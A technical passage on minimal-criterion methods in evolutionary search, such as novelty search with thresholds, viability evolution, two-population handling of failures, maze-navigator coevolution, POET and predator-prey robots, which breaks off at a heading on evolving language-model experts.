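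The percentile determines how many candidates fail in the long run. If the median stays constant, a threshold with $S = 0.25$ closes nine tenths of its gap to the median in about eight generations, and soon roughly half of the population fails. Gomes and colleagues also tried the 25th and 75th percentiles before choosing the median.

Their charging task was a fair test of the method because its fitness score is deceptive. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* reports that in 10 of 30 runs, evolution by fitness alone never did much better than its random starting population. Some of those runs produced robots that hardly moved, which saves energy but makes them less likely to find the station. In others, one robot occupied the station and the rest died. The search with a rising threshold used the same fitness score but consistently reached high fitness. It also spent less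 effort than plain novelty search on behaviours in which few robots survived.

In that study, a weighted sum of novelty and fitness did about as well as the threshold. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2014), in *PMCNS*, report that the threshold outperformed fitness-based evolution, plain novelty search and the weighted sum on two swarm tasks. So there is some evidence that using fitness as a test is better than blending it into the score, though the charging task didn't show this.

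The threshold can also follow the population exactly. In *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) evolved simulated predators and prey, resetting the threshold each generation to the current median. About half of each population then passes however good or bad it is, whereas in Chromaria the standard stayed fixed and the share that passed varied. Over 30 runs, the predators covered more of the possible behaviours than under selection by fitness alone (0.59 against 0.42, where 1 is even coverage), and their best fitness was about the same (0.91 against 0.88). The best prey were slightly worse, at 0.48 against 0.50. Selecting both sides by novelty alone gave the widest coverage but the weakest prey, at 0.37.

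This kind of threshold suits a contest, where fitness only has meaning relative to the opponents. It can't guarantee any particular standard, because if the whole population deteriorates, the test gets easier at the same rate.

### Tightening towards a fixed target

Viability evolution, which researchers at the Swiss university EPFL developed separately, also tightens its tests but has a place to stop. Maesani, Fernando and Floreano (2014), in *Artificial Evolution by Viability Rather than Competition*, illustrate it with an electronic filter that has to meet limits on three properties, including how strongly it blocks unwanted frequencies. A random design will almost never meet all three. The algorithm therefore proceeds as follows:

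1. It sets the limits wide enough to include the whole random starting population.
2. It moves all the limits towards their targets, just far enough to eliminate at least a chosen fraction of the population.
3. It lets the survivors reproduce, removing any offspring outside the current limits, until new viable candidates have replaced the number lost.
4. It tightens again, and stops when the limits reach the targets.

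The algorithm does not favor survivors that meet the limits by a wider margin, and it does not reward novelty. To keep one family from taking over, it is more likely to pick parents from small families, where a family is all the descendants of one member of the starting population. Step 3 waits for the population to recover, so the limits tighten faster when survivors produce viable offspring more easily. Progressive MCNS tightens on a schedule that does not take this into account.

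Maesani and colleagues compared the method with a standard genetic algorithm on ten test functions, 50 times each, and counted the distinct solutions each method found within the target limits. To make the comparison fair, they gave every solution above the target the same fitness in the genetic algorithm, so that both methods treated all passing candidates alike. Viability evolution still found more distinct solutions on nine of the ten functions and about as many on the other. Its advantage must therefore come from how the population approached the target. Part of the advantage came from the family rule, which also helped the genetic algorithm when they added it there.

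Viability evolution needed longer runs, but on the two functions where a fair comparison was possible, it used fewer evaluations for each separate target region it found. These problems all had only two or three parameters, and Maesani and colleagues leave open whether the method scales to larger ones.

### When a rising threshold becomes an objective again

Progressive MCNS favours fitter lines of descent in the long run, much as an objective function would, so deception can again be a problem. For example, a population might be stuck in a dead end with a median fitness of 0.6, where the only way out is through designs that score 0.3. Starting from 0 with $S = 0.25$, the threshold rises to 0.15, then 0.26, then 0.35, so from the third generation on, every candidate that takes the way out fails. With $S = 0.01$, the threshold takes 69 generations to pass 0.3, which gives novelty search much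 longer to get through. A slow threshold is therefore safer, but it will also block the way out if the population stays in the dead end long enough. The success of Gomes and colleagues on a deceptive task suggests that novelty search often gets through in time, though not that it always will.

The deciding factor is whether the threshold has an upper limit, and what sets that limit. Viability evolution behaves like a search with an objective until it reaches its targets. If it continued after that, it would have an ordinary minimal criterion, and everything within the limits would remain equally acceptable. The algorithm stopped on reaching its targets in the 2014 experiments, so they don't show how inventive the search would be afterwards.

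Without independent targets, the same method becomes ordinary optimisation. *Seeking Quality Diversity in Evolutionary Co-design of Morphology and Control* (2021) applies viability evolution to the body shapes of soft modular robots. The task had no specific requirements to meet, so the limit became "a limit on the worst fitness", which tightened towards the best value. Eliminating designs by threshold was therefore a way of improving fitness, perhaps with more diversity than usual. Maesani, Iacca and Floreano (2018), in *Memetic Viability Evolution for Constrained Optimization*, also use moving limits to steer an optimiser into the region where a problem's constraints hold, and judge it by how quickly it reaches the optimum. Their limits can loosen as well as tighten, which progressive MCNS does not allow.

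Progressive MCNS has no ceiling either, but adding one is easy. If $T$ is the level at which a candidate is good enough, the threshold becomes the smaller of $T$ and the update rule's value. The search still favours higher fitness over time below $T$, which risks deception, but it never distinguishes between candidates by fitness above $T$. The designer has to justify $T$ by what the candidates are for, because a ceiling taken from the best score so far would rise as the population improved.

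## Deciding what happens to candidates that fail

Minimal criteria novelty search in effect discards every candidate that fails. This is the simplest policy, but it can keep a search from reaching most of the candidates that would pass, because the only route between two groups of passing candidates may go through candidates that fail.

Suppose a machine has a plug and a socket, each either round or square, and passes if the two fit. If mutations change one part at a time, the search can get from a round pair to a square pair only through a machine whose parts don't fit, and under this policy that machine has no offspring. *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (Runarsson and Yao, 2000) describes such failures as potential bridges between passing regions. A search stuck on one side, as Chromaria's strict worlds may have been, can look healthy because most of its candidates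 may pass.

### How connected is the viable set?

Biologists have studied the same problem in genes. In *Percolation on the Fitness Hypercube and the Evolution of Reproductive Isolation*, Gavrilets and Gravner (1997) assumed that a genotype (a complete set of genes) is either viable or not. They pictured the result as a flat surface with many holes, which they called a "holey" fitness landscape.

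In the basic model, a genotype is a string of $n$ genes, each either 0 or 1. Two genotypes are neighbours if they differ in one gene, so each has $n$ neighbours. Each genotype is viable with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a viable genotype therefore has about $\lambda = np$ viable neighbours. Gravner, Pitman and Gavrilets (2007), in *Percolation on fitness landscapes*, explain what follows by comparing the network to a family tree. Start from one viable genotype, move to its viable neighbours, then to theirs. When $n$ is large these paths rarely meet at first, so the network grows like a family in which everyone has $\lambda$ children on average. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the family dies out. If it is above 1, the family dies out with probability $\delta$, the solution below 1 of

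$$\delta = e^{\lambda(\delta - 1)},$$

and otherwise keeps growing. The families that keep growing merge into one giant network. A giant network therefore appears when $p$ exceeds roughly $1/n$, which for 100 genes is 0.01.

| With 100 genes | $p = 0.03$ | $p = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|
| Viable neighbours per genotype, on average | 3 | 0.5 |
| Viable genotypes with no viable neighbour | About 5% | About 61% |
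| Viable genotypes in the giant network | About 94% | There is none |

At $p = 0.005$, more than $10^{27}$ genotypes are viable. But a search that starts from one of them, changes one gene at a time and discards every failure can reach only one other viable genotype on average. Even at $p = 0.03$, about 6 per cent of viable genotypes lie outside the giant network. Connecting them all requires $p$ to be above one half, because below that value the expected number of isolated viable genotypes, $2^n p(1-p)^n$, grows exponentially with $n$.

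Larger mutations let the search step over a single failing genotype. If a mutation can alter one or two genes, each genotype has 5,050 neighbours instead of 100, and at $p = 0.005$ about 25 of them are viable. However, the search still needs about 200 offspring for each one that passes.

### Real criteria are not random

In practice, viability is correlated, meaning that similar candidates tend to pass or fail together. Gravner and colleagues worked out what this does in several models and found that the effects depend heavily on the kind of correlation.

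In one model, some neighbouring genotypes produce the same organism, so they are viable or not as a block. If each genotype has on average half a neighbour of this kind, the threshold halves, so $p = 0.005$ is borderline for 100 genes. The threshold is lowest when the average is about one. Above that it rises again, because a large share of genotypes then belongs to a single block, which is probably not viable. These results rest on a heuristic argument, which simulations with up to 20 genes support. In another model, organisms have continuous traits and are viable if they lie close enough to one of many randomly placed peaks. The threshold is then roughly $1/2^n$ for $n$ traits. For ten traits that would be about one in a thousand, compared with one in ten for ten independent genes, although both formulas are meant for large $n$.

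The model closest to a designed test forbids certain pairs of gene values. With 100 genes and about 50 forbidden pairs chosen at random, only about four genotypes in a million are viable on average, less than a thousandth of the proportion in the disconnected case above. Yet the chance that all the viable genotypes form a single network is about 91 per cent, according to Gravner and colleagues' formula for very large $n$.

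These results are about genes, so applying them to designed criteria is an inference. But many designed criteria consist of rules about which features may not go together, so the forbidden-pairs model is probably a better guide than independent coin tosses. If so, a low pass rate among random candidates shows that passing candidates are hard to find, but is weak evidence about whether the search can move from one to another. A designer can test that more directly by starting several runs from very different passing seeds and checking whether any run reaches the regions the others explore.

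### Penalties and repair

A milder policy than discarding failures is to let them compete at a disadvantage. In a search with an objective function $f$, the usual method is to subtract a penalty:

$$W(x) = f(x) - r\,P(x).$$

$P(x)$ measures how badly $x$ breaks the requirement, and is zero for a pass, while $r$ sets how much that counts. For the five invented walking robots, suppose a fall gives $P = 1$. The sprinter covers twelve metres and falls, and the strider covers ten without falling. The sprinter still ranks first with $r = 1$, but drops to second with $r = 5$ and last with $r = 20$, where it is in practice discarded.

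The outcome therefore depends on $r$. In *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008) object that nobody knows how to calculate $r$ from basic principles. Runarsson and Yao add that the best value can change from one stage of a search to the next. They avoid $r$ by sorting the population by repeatedly comparing pairs of candidates. If both candidates pass, the one with the better objective score ranks higher. If at least one fails, the program compares them by objective score with a fixed probability, and otherwise by how badly they break the constraints.

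They tested this on 13 benchmark problems with 30 runs each. A probability of 0.45 worked well. Setting it to zero, which ranks every failure below every pass, gave worse results on six of the problems and about the same on the other seven. One of the six has a passing region made up of many separate spheres, where failing candidates ought to be useful as bridges from one sphere to another. But a slightly higher probability can be too lenient. At 0.475, the search found a passing solution to one problem in only 6 of 30 runs.

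Penalties are a poor fit for a minimal criterion because a failing candidate with a good enough score can still outrank a passing one, which a pass/fail test is meant to prevent. In novelty search, it is also unclear where to apply the penalty. It could reduce the failing candidate's own novelty score, or it could change the distance between that candidate and nearby passing ones.

Repair avoids the trade by altering a failed candidate until it passes. In the plug-and-socket example, a program could change the socket to match the plug, so that one mutation is enough to cross the gap instead of two. Knowing what to change can be difficult. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2015), in *Constrained Novelty Search*, evolved maps for strategy games. When a map had too many player bases, their program removed one at random, but when an obstacle cut a base off from the rest of the map, they had no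 straightforward repair. They note that writing a repair procedure takes a lot of knowledge of the domain and is often as hard as solving the original problem.

### A second population for failures

Kimbrough and colleagues keep the failures but stop them from competing with candidates that pass. Their method works as follows:

1. The program tests every candidate and puts it in a passing or a failing population.
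2. In the passing population, it selects parents by the objective function alone.
3. In the failing population, it selects parents by how little they break the constraints, and ignores the objective.
4. Each population breeds separately, but the program tests all the offspring and moves any that belong in the other population.

One run on an optimisation problem with seven variables, four of them yes/no choices, used 50 candidates in each population. Failing parents produced about 3.5 passing offspring per generation over the first hundred generations and 3.3 over the last hundred of the 5,000. The best known solution needs a particular combination of the four yes/no choices, which appeared among the passing candidates in generation 20 and then died out there. It appeared among the failures in generation 26 and persisted in most later generations. If the program had discarded failures, the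 search would have had to rediscover the combination among the passing candidates.

This is one run on one problem, although Kimbrough and colleagues call it typical of their experience. They also give reasons why the second population might not help. It gathers close to the boundary between passing and failing. In this run, its average violation fell from 0.28 in the first hundred generations to 0.013 in the last. That is useful when the best solutions lie near the boundary, as they often do in optimisation. But if they lie well inside the passing region, the second population may only slow the search or draw it towards solutions at the edge that are good but not the best.

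With separate populations for candidates that pass and candidates that fail, the test is no longer strictly a minimal criterion, because candidates that fail can also reproduce. It now determines which candidates count as results. The outcome still doesn't have to depend on the margin by which a candidate passes, provided that selection within the passing population doesn't use that margin.

### Novelty search with two populations

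Liapis and colleagues added the second population to novelty search. Their maps are grids of open tiles, obstacles, bases and resources. A map passes if paths connect every base to every other base and to every resource. A map's novelty depends on the share of its tiles that differ from those of its nearest neighbours.

They tried two versions. In feasible-infeasible novelty search (FINS), passing maps compete by novelty, and failing maps compete to come closest to passing, measured by

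$$f_{\mathrm{inf}} = \frac{u_b}{B(B-1)} + \frac{u_r}{RB},$$

where $B$ and $R$ are the numbers of bases and resources, $u_b$ counts blocked connections between bases, and $u_r$ counts blocked connections between bases and resources. If a map has two bases and four resources, and neither base can reach one of the resources, then two of the eight base-to-resource connections are blocked and the score is 0.25. In the dual version, failing maps also compete by novelty, but only against one another.

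Out of a million random maps, about 30,000 passed at the small size (8 by 8 tiles), 852 at the medium size (12 by 12) and 10 at the large size (16 by 16). Each method had 50 runs of 100 generations with 100 maps in total. The following results are for searches that made new maps mainly by combining two parents. Diversity is the average share of tiles that differ between the passing maps at the end.

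| Maps | Method | Runs that found a passing map | Passing maps at the end | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Novelty search | 50 | 14.7 | 0.52 |
| Small | MCNS | 50 | 96.7 | 0.40 |
| Small | FINS | 50 | 51.6 | 0.47 |
| Small | Dual version | 50 | 48.9 | 0.52 |
| Medium | Novelty search | 50 | 1.2 | 0.19 |
| Medium | MCNS | 43 | 94.7 | 0.30 |
| Medium | FINS | 50 | 50.1 | 0.42 |
| Medium | Dual version | 50 | 47.5 | 0.48 |
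| Large | Novelty search | 34 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| Large | MCNS | 7 | 85.9 | 0.18 |
| Large | FINS | 50 | 48.9 | 0.36 |
| Large | Dual version | 30 | 44.1 | 0.29 |

Minimal criteria novelty search (MCNS) ended with by far the most passing maps, but they resembled one another. Plain novelty search often found a passing map and lost it in the next generation, because it didn't select for passing. Feasible-infeasible novelty search (FINS) found its first large passing map after 8.5 generations on average, because it favored failing maps that were closer to passing.

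MCNS struggled on the larger maps partly because it began with a long random phase. To remove that handicap, Liapis and colleagues put one hand-made passing map into the starting population. On large maps, diversity was then 0.27 for MCNS, 0.36 for FINS and 0.43 for the dual version. So discarding failures seems to have reduced diversity even when the search started with a passing map. The dual version's lead also suggests using FINS when passing candidates are hard to find and the dual version when a seed is available.

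The advantage nearly disappeared, however, when the program made new maps by mutation alone. Every method then found passing maps in all 50 runs, and on large maps the diversity was 0.54 for both MCNS and FINS and 0.52 for the dual version. With the hand-made map added, MCNS was slightly ahead. Each mutation changed between 5 and 20 per cent of the tiles, or up to 51 tiles on a large map. Changes that large can probably cross most gaps between passing regions, much as two-gene mutations do in the model. The drawback is that only about 32 of the 100 maps under MCNS passed at the end, compared with 86 when it combined parents. Liapis and colleagues also warn that comparing maps tile by tile may overstate the diversity that mutation produces, because any scattered change counts as variety.

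FINS and the dual version each gave significantly more diversity than MCNS in 28 of the 42 comparisons, which included other population sizes and starting populations. Most of the exceptions had populations of 20 or 50. The second population also needs a limit on how many offspring it produces, so both versions require passing maps to produce at least half of the total. Without that rule, the dual version often ended with a single passing map on the larger sizes.

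A designer should therefore try larger mutations before adding a second population. If the larger mutations give enough variety, discarding failures is simpler, and the criterion keeps its plain meaning.

### When the failures are unsafe

Keeping failed candidates does no harm when they are unplayable maps. Sentient Sketchbook, the design tool that prompted this work on maps, runs FINS while a person draws a level and shows only the suggestions that pass. Keeping failures is much harder to justify when the criterion is a safety requirement. Using them as stepping stones may preserve variety, but the search then keeps running and breeding candidates that somebody has judged unacceptable. None of these studies dealt with safety, so any advice for that case is an inference from them.

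Keeping failed candidates and breeding from them is tolerable in a simulation when the harm is an event and the simulation contains all of it. A simulated robot that falls on a simulated bystander hurts no one, and its descendants may learn to walk. The candidate must have no way of acting outside the simulation, which is easy to arrange for a walking robot and much harder for a program that needs a network connection to work. Simulation does not help when the design itself is dangerous. A working recipe for a poison is dangerous even when it is only stored on a disk, and a population of failures would be a growing collection of such recipes.

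The choice of method matters even inside a suitable simulation. The dual version rewards failures for being new, so under a safety test it would favour candidates that are unsafe in new ways. FINS at least pushes failures towards passing, but it is likely to gather them just outside the limit. Many of their passing offspring will then land just inside it, where a small error in the test matters most. Some failures will also outperform everything that passes. In the run that Kimbrough and colleagues traced, one failure beat the best permitted solution while breaking a single limit, with a value of 4.87 where 4.64 was allowed. They regard this as useful information about what relaxing the limit would be worth, and it is useful when the limit is a budget. When the limit is there for safety, such results keep giving whoever runs the search reasons to loosen the test.

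If the simulation can't contain the harm, it is safer to discard failures and get variety from larger mutations, several different seeds, or repairs made before a candidate runs. But discarding a failure only stops it from reproducing. If the test depends on behaviour, the program has already run the candidate once by the time it fails.

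## Letting two populations test each other

In the searches described so far, the designer wrote the test, even where a formula later moved the threshold. Soros and colleagues, for instance, set the colour match for each Chromaria world before its run began. Minimal criterion coevolution (MCC) leaves part of the test to the search. It evolves two populations side by side, and a member of either can reproduce only if it passes a test that the other population supplies. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) introduced the method with a population of mazes and a population of navigators, which are simulated robots steered by neural networks.

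### The two rules

- A navigator may reproduce if it solves at least one maze in the current maze population.
- A maze may reproduce if at least one current navigator solves it.

Let $S(n,m)$ equal 1 if navigator $n$ solves maze $m$, and 0 otherwise. If $N$ is the current set of navigators and $M$ the current set of mazes, the two tests are

$$C_N(n) = \max_{m \in M} S(n,m), \qquad C_M(m) = \max_{n \in N} S(n,m).$$

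The maximum of a row of zeros and ones shows only whether the row contains a 1. A navigator that solves ten mazes therefore gets the same result as one that solves a single maze, and a maze gets no credit for being hard. The search supplies the mazes, but the designer still decides what counts as solving one, for example reaching the goal before time runs out.

In outline, a run repeats three steps. The program first copies some members of each population with small random changes. It then tests the new navigators on the current mazes and the current navigators on the new mazes. Finally, it adds the new members that pass. If a population is full, removing the oldest members is the obvious way to make room, since it needs no ranking.

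Like minimal criteria novelty search (MCNS), MCC may need a seed, but one is usually easy to provide here because the designer can start with nearly empty mazes.

MCC needs no behaviour description or archive, because it never compares two navigators or two mazes. The variety has to come from the mazes. Each new maze that passes gives navigators another way to pass and reproduce, which fits Soros and Stanley's proposal that new individuals should create new ways to meet the criterion. Brant and Stanley's abstract reports that a single run produced a broad range of maze layouts and successful routes, with the mazes becoming more complex. They present this as a sign that the approach is viable and as a step towards open-ended search, and results from one kind of maze can't support a much stronger claim.

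### Three mazes and three navigators

Suppose the mazes are a straight corridor, a corridor with one bend, and a spiral. Navigator A can only drive straight ahead, B can also turn left, and C drives in circles.

| | Corridor | Bend | Spiral | May it reproduce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator A | Solves | Fails | Fails | Yes |
| Navigator B | Solves | Solves | Fails | Yes |
| Navigator C | Fails | Fails | Fails | No |
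| May the maze reproduce? | Yes | Yes | No | |

B is a better navigator than A, but both are equally eligible to reproduce. The corridor and the bend are also equally eligible, although two navigators solve the corridor and only one solves the bend. The spiral leaves no offspring, even if a descendant of B could have solved it fifty rounds later.

In the next round, B has a child, D, that can turn right as well as left, and the bend has a child with a second bend in the opposite direction. Only D solves this zigzag, so the zigzag passes because of D. The population now contains a maze that none of the first three navigators could have solved, although the program never measured difficulty.

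If the zigzag had appeared one round before D, it would have failed and disappeared. Old skills are also unprotected, so a child of D that solves the zigzag but gets lost in the straight corridor still passes.

Rewarding the mazes for defeating navigators would push difficulty up faster, and researchers tried that kind of contest long before MCC. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) discusses a well-known case in which W. Daniel Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put numbers in order, against a population of tests. Such contests can break down when one side gets too far ahead. If every test defeats every network, all the networks score the same and selection can't favor the better ones. Researchers call this disengagement. *Caring versus Sharing* studies a remedy that moderates the "virulence" of the winning side, in effect giving it less credit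 for overwhelming its opponents. MCC avoids this problem more simply, because a maze that defeats every navigator has no offspring.

### Why mazes can get harder without a score

The argument is the one that Gould made about the complexity of life. A maze can't have fewer than zero walls, and a run starts close to that minimum, so random change has more room to move up than down. Suppose that each mutation adds or removes one wall with equal chance and that every maze passes. After $t$ mutations, a line of mazes that began empty has on average about

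$$\sqrt{\frac{2t}{\pi}}$$

walls. That is about 8 walls after 100 mutations and about 80 after 10,000. The mazes become more complex without anything favouring complexity, but slowly, since ten times as many walls takes a hundred times as many mutations.

Navigators affect this process because a wall survives only in a maze that at least one of them can solve. As their abilities become more varied, a wider range of mazes can pass. If the easy mazes drop out by chance, later navigators have to solve harder ones to reproduce.

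But easy mazes can crowd out harder ones because more of their offspring pass, just as the standing robot's descendants crowded out the strider's. The search can still move towards complexity if mutations add walls more often than they remove them, or because complicated mazes far outnumber simple ones. A rise in complexity may therefore be due much more to how the program mutates mazes than to the navigators. A control run could separate the two effects by evolving mazes with the same mutations but letting every maze reproduce. Only the difference in complexity between the two runs would be evidence about the criterion.

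In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) similarly argue that complexity in MCC can arise only through drift, because the current population has to solve each new problem immediately. For example, an agent might be able to learn, with some training, to solve a problem slightly harder than one it already solves, but MCC deletes the harder problem because no current agent solves it. They also object that MCC puts no pressure on a navigator to improve once it has solved a maze. A navigator that reaches the goal by a long, wasteful route passes, and so do its equally wasteful descendants.

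### Bigger mazes, robot bodies and pictures

A maze of fixed size eventually runs out of room for walls, which limits what the search can produce. Brant therefore extended the method to mazes that can expand without a built-in limit. Any claim of open-endedness required this change, but size alone is weak evidence of novelty. Given enough time, a robot that follows one wall can get through any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary. If navigators learned to do this, the mazes could keep growing while the navigators had nothing more to learn.

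Brant also applied MCC to walking robots, with bodies in one population and controllers in the other, and it produced increasingly complex bodies with controllers that could move them. The rules carry over easily from mazes. A body passes if at least one controller can make it work, and a controller passes if it can make at least one body work. But while reaching the goal is a natural standard for a maze, a body has no equivalent, so someone has to choose a minimum distance or some other threshold. That choice brings back all the difficulties of setting strictness. If the test is lax, a body that twitches forward a few centimetres would pass.

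The designer has even more to decide in art. *Minimal criterion artist collective* (2022) extends MCC to making images and music. The method needs no training data, so the design of the creative medium matters more. A picture has no goal to reach, so the designer also has to invent what counts as a pass between the two populations.

### Limiting how many navigators a maze supports

Under the basic rules, the whole navigator population can pass by solving one easy maze, such as a straight corridor, and the other mazes then have no effect on which navigators pass. In *Diversity preservation in minimal criterion coevolution through resource limitation*, Brant and Stanley (2020) limit how many navigators can use each maze to pass. This preserves variety without measuring how genetically similar the candidates are.

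With 20 mazes and a limit of three navigators each, at most 60 navigators can pass. The corridor can support only three of them. To fill a population of 60, navigators have to use every maze to its limit. The limit therefore makes it an advantage to solve a maze that few others can, although no score records it.

The way the program allocates places can affect how many navigators pass. Suppose that each maze in the earlier example can support only one navigator. If A uses the corridor and B uses the bend, both pass. If B takes the corridor first, A fails, although the bend still has a free place. The program can avoid this by assigning places so that as many navigators as possible pass, or it can let chance in the order of arrival affect which ones pass.

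With the limit, a navigator can fail even if it solves several mazes, because all of them may already be full. Anyone who wants to use the results to judge what navigators can do should therefore record separately whether each navigator solved a maze and whether that maze had room. A copy of a passing navigator can also fail if the original took the last place.

*Caring versus Sharing* compares moderating virulence with resource sharing, an older technique for maintaining diversity, in a simple matching game. Sharing encouraged variety by creating niches but was prone to "mediocre stability", in which both populations settle into an arrangement that works well enough and stop improving. That kind of sharing operates on a fitness score, so the result may not carry over to a limit on passes. Still, MCC could stagnate in the same way, with three navigators in each of twenty mazes and no change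 for the rest of the run.

### POET, which trains the agents as well

POET keeps the idea of evolving problems together with solutions and drops the requirement that somebody solve each problem immediately. Its problems are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, made of gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. Each course has its own paired agent, a neural network that controls the walker. The search begins with flat ground and an untrained network, and then works as follows:

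1. At intervals, POET finds the courses whose paired agents score at least 200. It picks parents from these courses at random and makes up to 512 mutated courses.
2. It admits a new course only if the agent paired with it scores between 50 and 300. A further limit applies to how many courses it admits at once.
3. In every round, it trains each agent on its own course. It tries 512 slightly altered versions of the network and shifts the network towards the alterations that scored well.
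4. At intervals, it tries each agent on the other courses. An agent that beats the current occupant of a course replaces it there.

When there are too many courses, POET removes the oldest.

An agent earns points for moving forward and loses small amounts for tilting its body and using its motors. A fall subtracts 100 points and ends the trial. The agent solves a course if it reaches the far end and scores at least 230. An agent that falls can still reach the lower bound of 50 if it had about 150 points before the fall. The scores below are invented, and the agent reaches the end in the last two rows.

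| Agent's score on a new course | POET's admission test | If the course had to be solved already, as in MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Rejected as too hard | Rejected |
| 120 | Admitted | Rejected |
| 250 | Admitted | Admitted |
| 310 | Rejected as too easy | Admitted |

The course with a score of 120 is the kind of slightly harder problem that MCC discards, but POET admits it and trains an agent on it. The upper bound is quite loose, since POET also admits a course with a score of 250, which its agent already solves. The lower bound is only a guess about what training can achieve. An agent may score 60 on a course and never improve, and the course then stays in the population until it is old enough to be removed.

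POET therefore mixes pass/fail tests with ordinary optimisation. The threshold for parents is a strict minimal criterion, because courses whose agents score 210 and 290 are equally likely to be picked. The band from 50 to 300 is also a pass/fail test, with an upper limit added. Training and transfer instead optimise an objective function, separately for each course. Training raises an agent's score on a fixed course, and transfer keeps whichever agent scores higher.

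It is less clear how POET chooses among new courses when too many pass. Wang and colleagues describe the algorithm as giving priority to the most novel courses, which would make it resemble MCNS. But when they describe the experiment, they write that POET admits the lowest-scoring courses first. Under that rule, a course scoring 55 is admitted before one scoring 200. A course's position within the band therefore matters, and the band isn't a minimal criterion in the full sense, at least when places are short.

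Wang and colleagues tested whether the courses were hard by training new agents directly on three that POET had produced and solved, using the same training method. They made five attempts on each course, each lasting up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, compared with the 230 needed to solve a course. The new agents learned to walk up to an obstacle and freeze, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. This is another example of deception, which POET's agents got past by learning on other courses first.

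The comparison is strong evidence that a growing collection of courses helps, but weaker evidence that the admission test does, because direct training also lacked the gradual sequence of courses and the transfers between them. Wang and colleagues single out transfer as essential. The comparison also favored POET because POET had chosen the courses by what its own agents could learn.

*Enhanced POET* (2020) measures whether such a search is still making progress with a running count of novel environments created and solved. An average score wouldn't work because the courses change. A course adds one to the count if it passed the admission test as something new and an agent later solved it. Inventing impossible courses therefore doesn't raise the count, and neither does solving old ones again. The count can never fall, so progress is measured by how fast it rises, and the search has stalled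 if it stays flat. However, every course that qualifies counts equally, so a hundred minor variations on a staircase, if the novelty measure accepted them, would add a hundred times as much as one remarkable new course.

### Predators and prey

A successful trial satisfies both the maze's test and the navigator's, whereas a catch satisfies the predator's test and kills the prey. *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (Kachler and Miras, 2023) used this conflict between predator and prey to examine whether open-ended evolution needs an explicit criterion for reproduction.

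The experiment put thirty simulated spider-shaped robots in a walled square, with 16 prey and 14 predators at the start, and ran the simulation ten times for 6,000 seconds. The robots' bodies never changed, and they all shared the same walking controller. Only a small neural network evolved, which controlled whether a robot steered left or right and which of two tags it wore. Robots could see an opponent only if both wore the same tag, so prey could disappear from a predator's view by switching tags.

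A predator robot reproduced by catching a prey robot, and its offspring took over the prey's body. If a predator went too long without a catch, it died, and the nearest prey reproduced if it was within a set distance. Kachler and Miras call the predators' criterion explicit and the prey's implicit. Each new robot had a one-in-three chance of getting a random network instead of an inherited one. The program kept at least seven of each species alive.

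About two thirds of newborns inherit their networks, and the rest get random ones. If inheritance didn't help, about two thirds of the successful predators would therefore have inherited networks. The actual share was 0.725. Assuming that inherited networks made up two thirds of the predators, they were about 32 per cent more likely than random ones to catch something. For prey, Kachler and Miras counted those that got caught, so a lower share is better. It was 0.65, which is hardly different from chance.

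The results for speed were similar. Predators approached their targets at 1.95 centimetres per second on average, and within 1,000 seconds the inherited ones outperformed random ones. Prey moved away at only 0.67 centimetres per second, and about half the time they did no better than random. On average, 60 per cent of prey were close to the walls, compared with 39 per cent of predators, possibly because prey fled in a straight line and couldn't sense the wall.

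Kachler and Miras suggest that the explicit criterion put more pressure on the predators, and conclude that adaptation seemed to depend on it. Their experiment can't really establish this, because it compares predators with prey rather than the same species with and without the criterion. Chasing and fleeing are different tasks, and a robot that can't sense walls is probably worse off when it flees.

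A simpler explanation for the prey's poor showing is that a prey could reproduce only if it was close to a predator when the predator died. Escaping kept the prey alive but took it away from where it could reproduce. The prey's test was a bad match for the skill that Kachler and Miras measured, and making the test explicit wouldn't have helped if it still rewarded standing near predators. A better experiment would compare the original rule with one that lets prey reproduce after surviving a chase.

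The experiment also measured whether the robots improved, which is different from whether they kept producing anything new. Predators that turn more reliably towards their prey have adapted, but a conventional search could produce that improvement too.

### Solvable by whom?

The predators show the main weakness of using another population as the test. They passed by catching prey that were little better than random at escaping, so passing showed only that a predator could catch those prey. Likewise, passing in MCC guarantees only that a maze can be solved by a current navigator, or that a navigator can solve a current maze. Either population can get worse without any individual failing.

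A navigator and a maze can each let the other pass with almost no skill. Suppose a navigator ignores its sensors and always drives forward for three seconds, turns left, and drives on. If one maze happens to leave that path clear, the navigator passes by solving it, and the maze passes because it was solved. The maze's offspring can then add any number of walls away from the path and still pass. A measure of maze complexity would rise steadily, even though the navigator still drives the same route.

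Requiring a navigator to solve several mazes makes it harder to pass with a fixed route. In the example with three mazes, a requirement of two would exclude A and keep B. But it would also make the test stricter at the start of a run, when few navigators can solve anything, and a fixed route could still pass if the mazes it solves are near-copies of one another. Starting each navigator from several positions in the same maze would detect a fixed route more directly.

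Even with these changes, the test only measures the two populations against each other. For an outside measure, a designer can keep a set of mazes that never evolve or affect reproduction, and periodically test a sample of navigators on them. If the navigators keep solving the evolving mazes but solve fewer of the fixed ones, they have specialised or lost skills. Keeping some early navigators also helps, since a new maze that they can solve probably isn't meaningfully harder than the old ones.

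A fixed set of mazes only detects the problem. If every candidate has to have some property, whatever the other population is like, the designer needs a second test that doesn't depend on that population, and a candidate has to pass both:

$$C(x) = C_{\mathrm{other}}(x)\,C_{\mathrm{fixed}}(x).$$

The fixed test for the navigators might be that a robot never hits a wall above a certain speed. Without this test, a robot that reaches the goal by ramming the walls would pass, and so would the maze it solved.

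## Minimal criteria in searches over language models and coding agents

AC/DC, described in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026), evolves a group of small language models intended to answer more questions between them than one large model. The models face a fixed test, while the tasks they work on face a test that depends on the models. It takes this idea from minimal criterion coevolution (MCC).

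### The AC/DC loop

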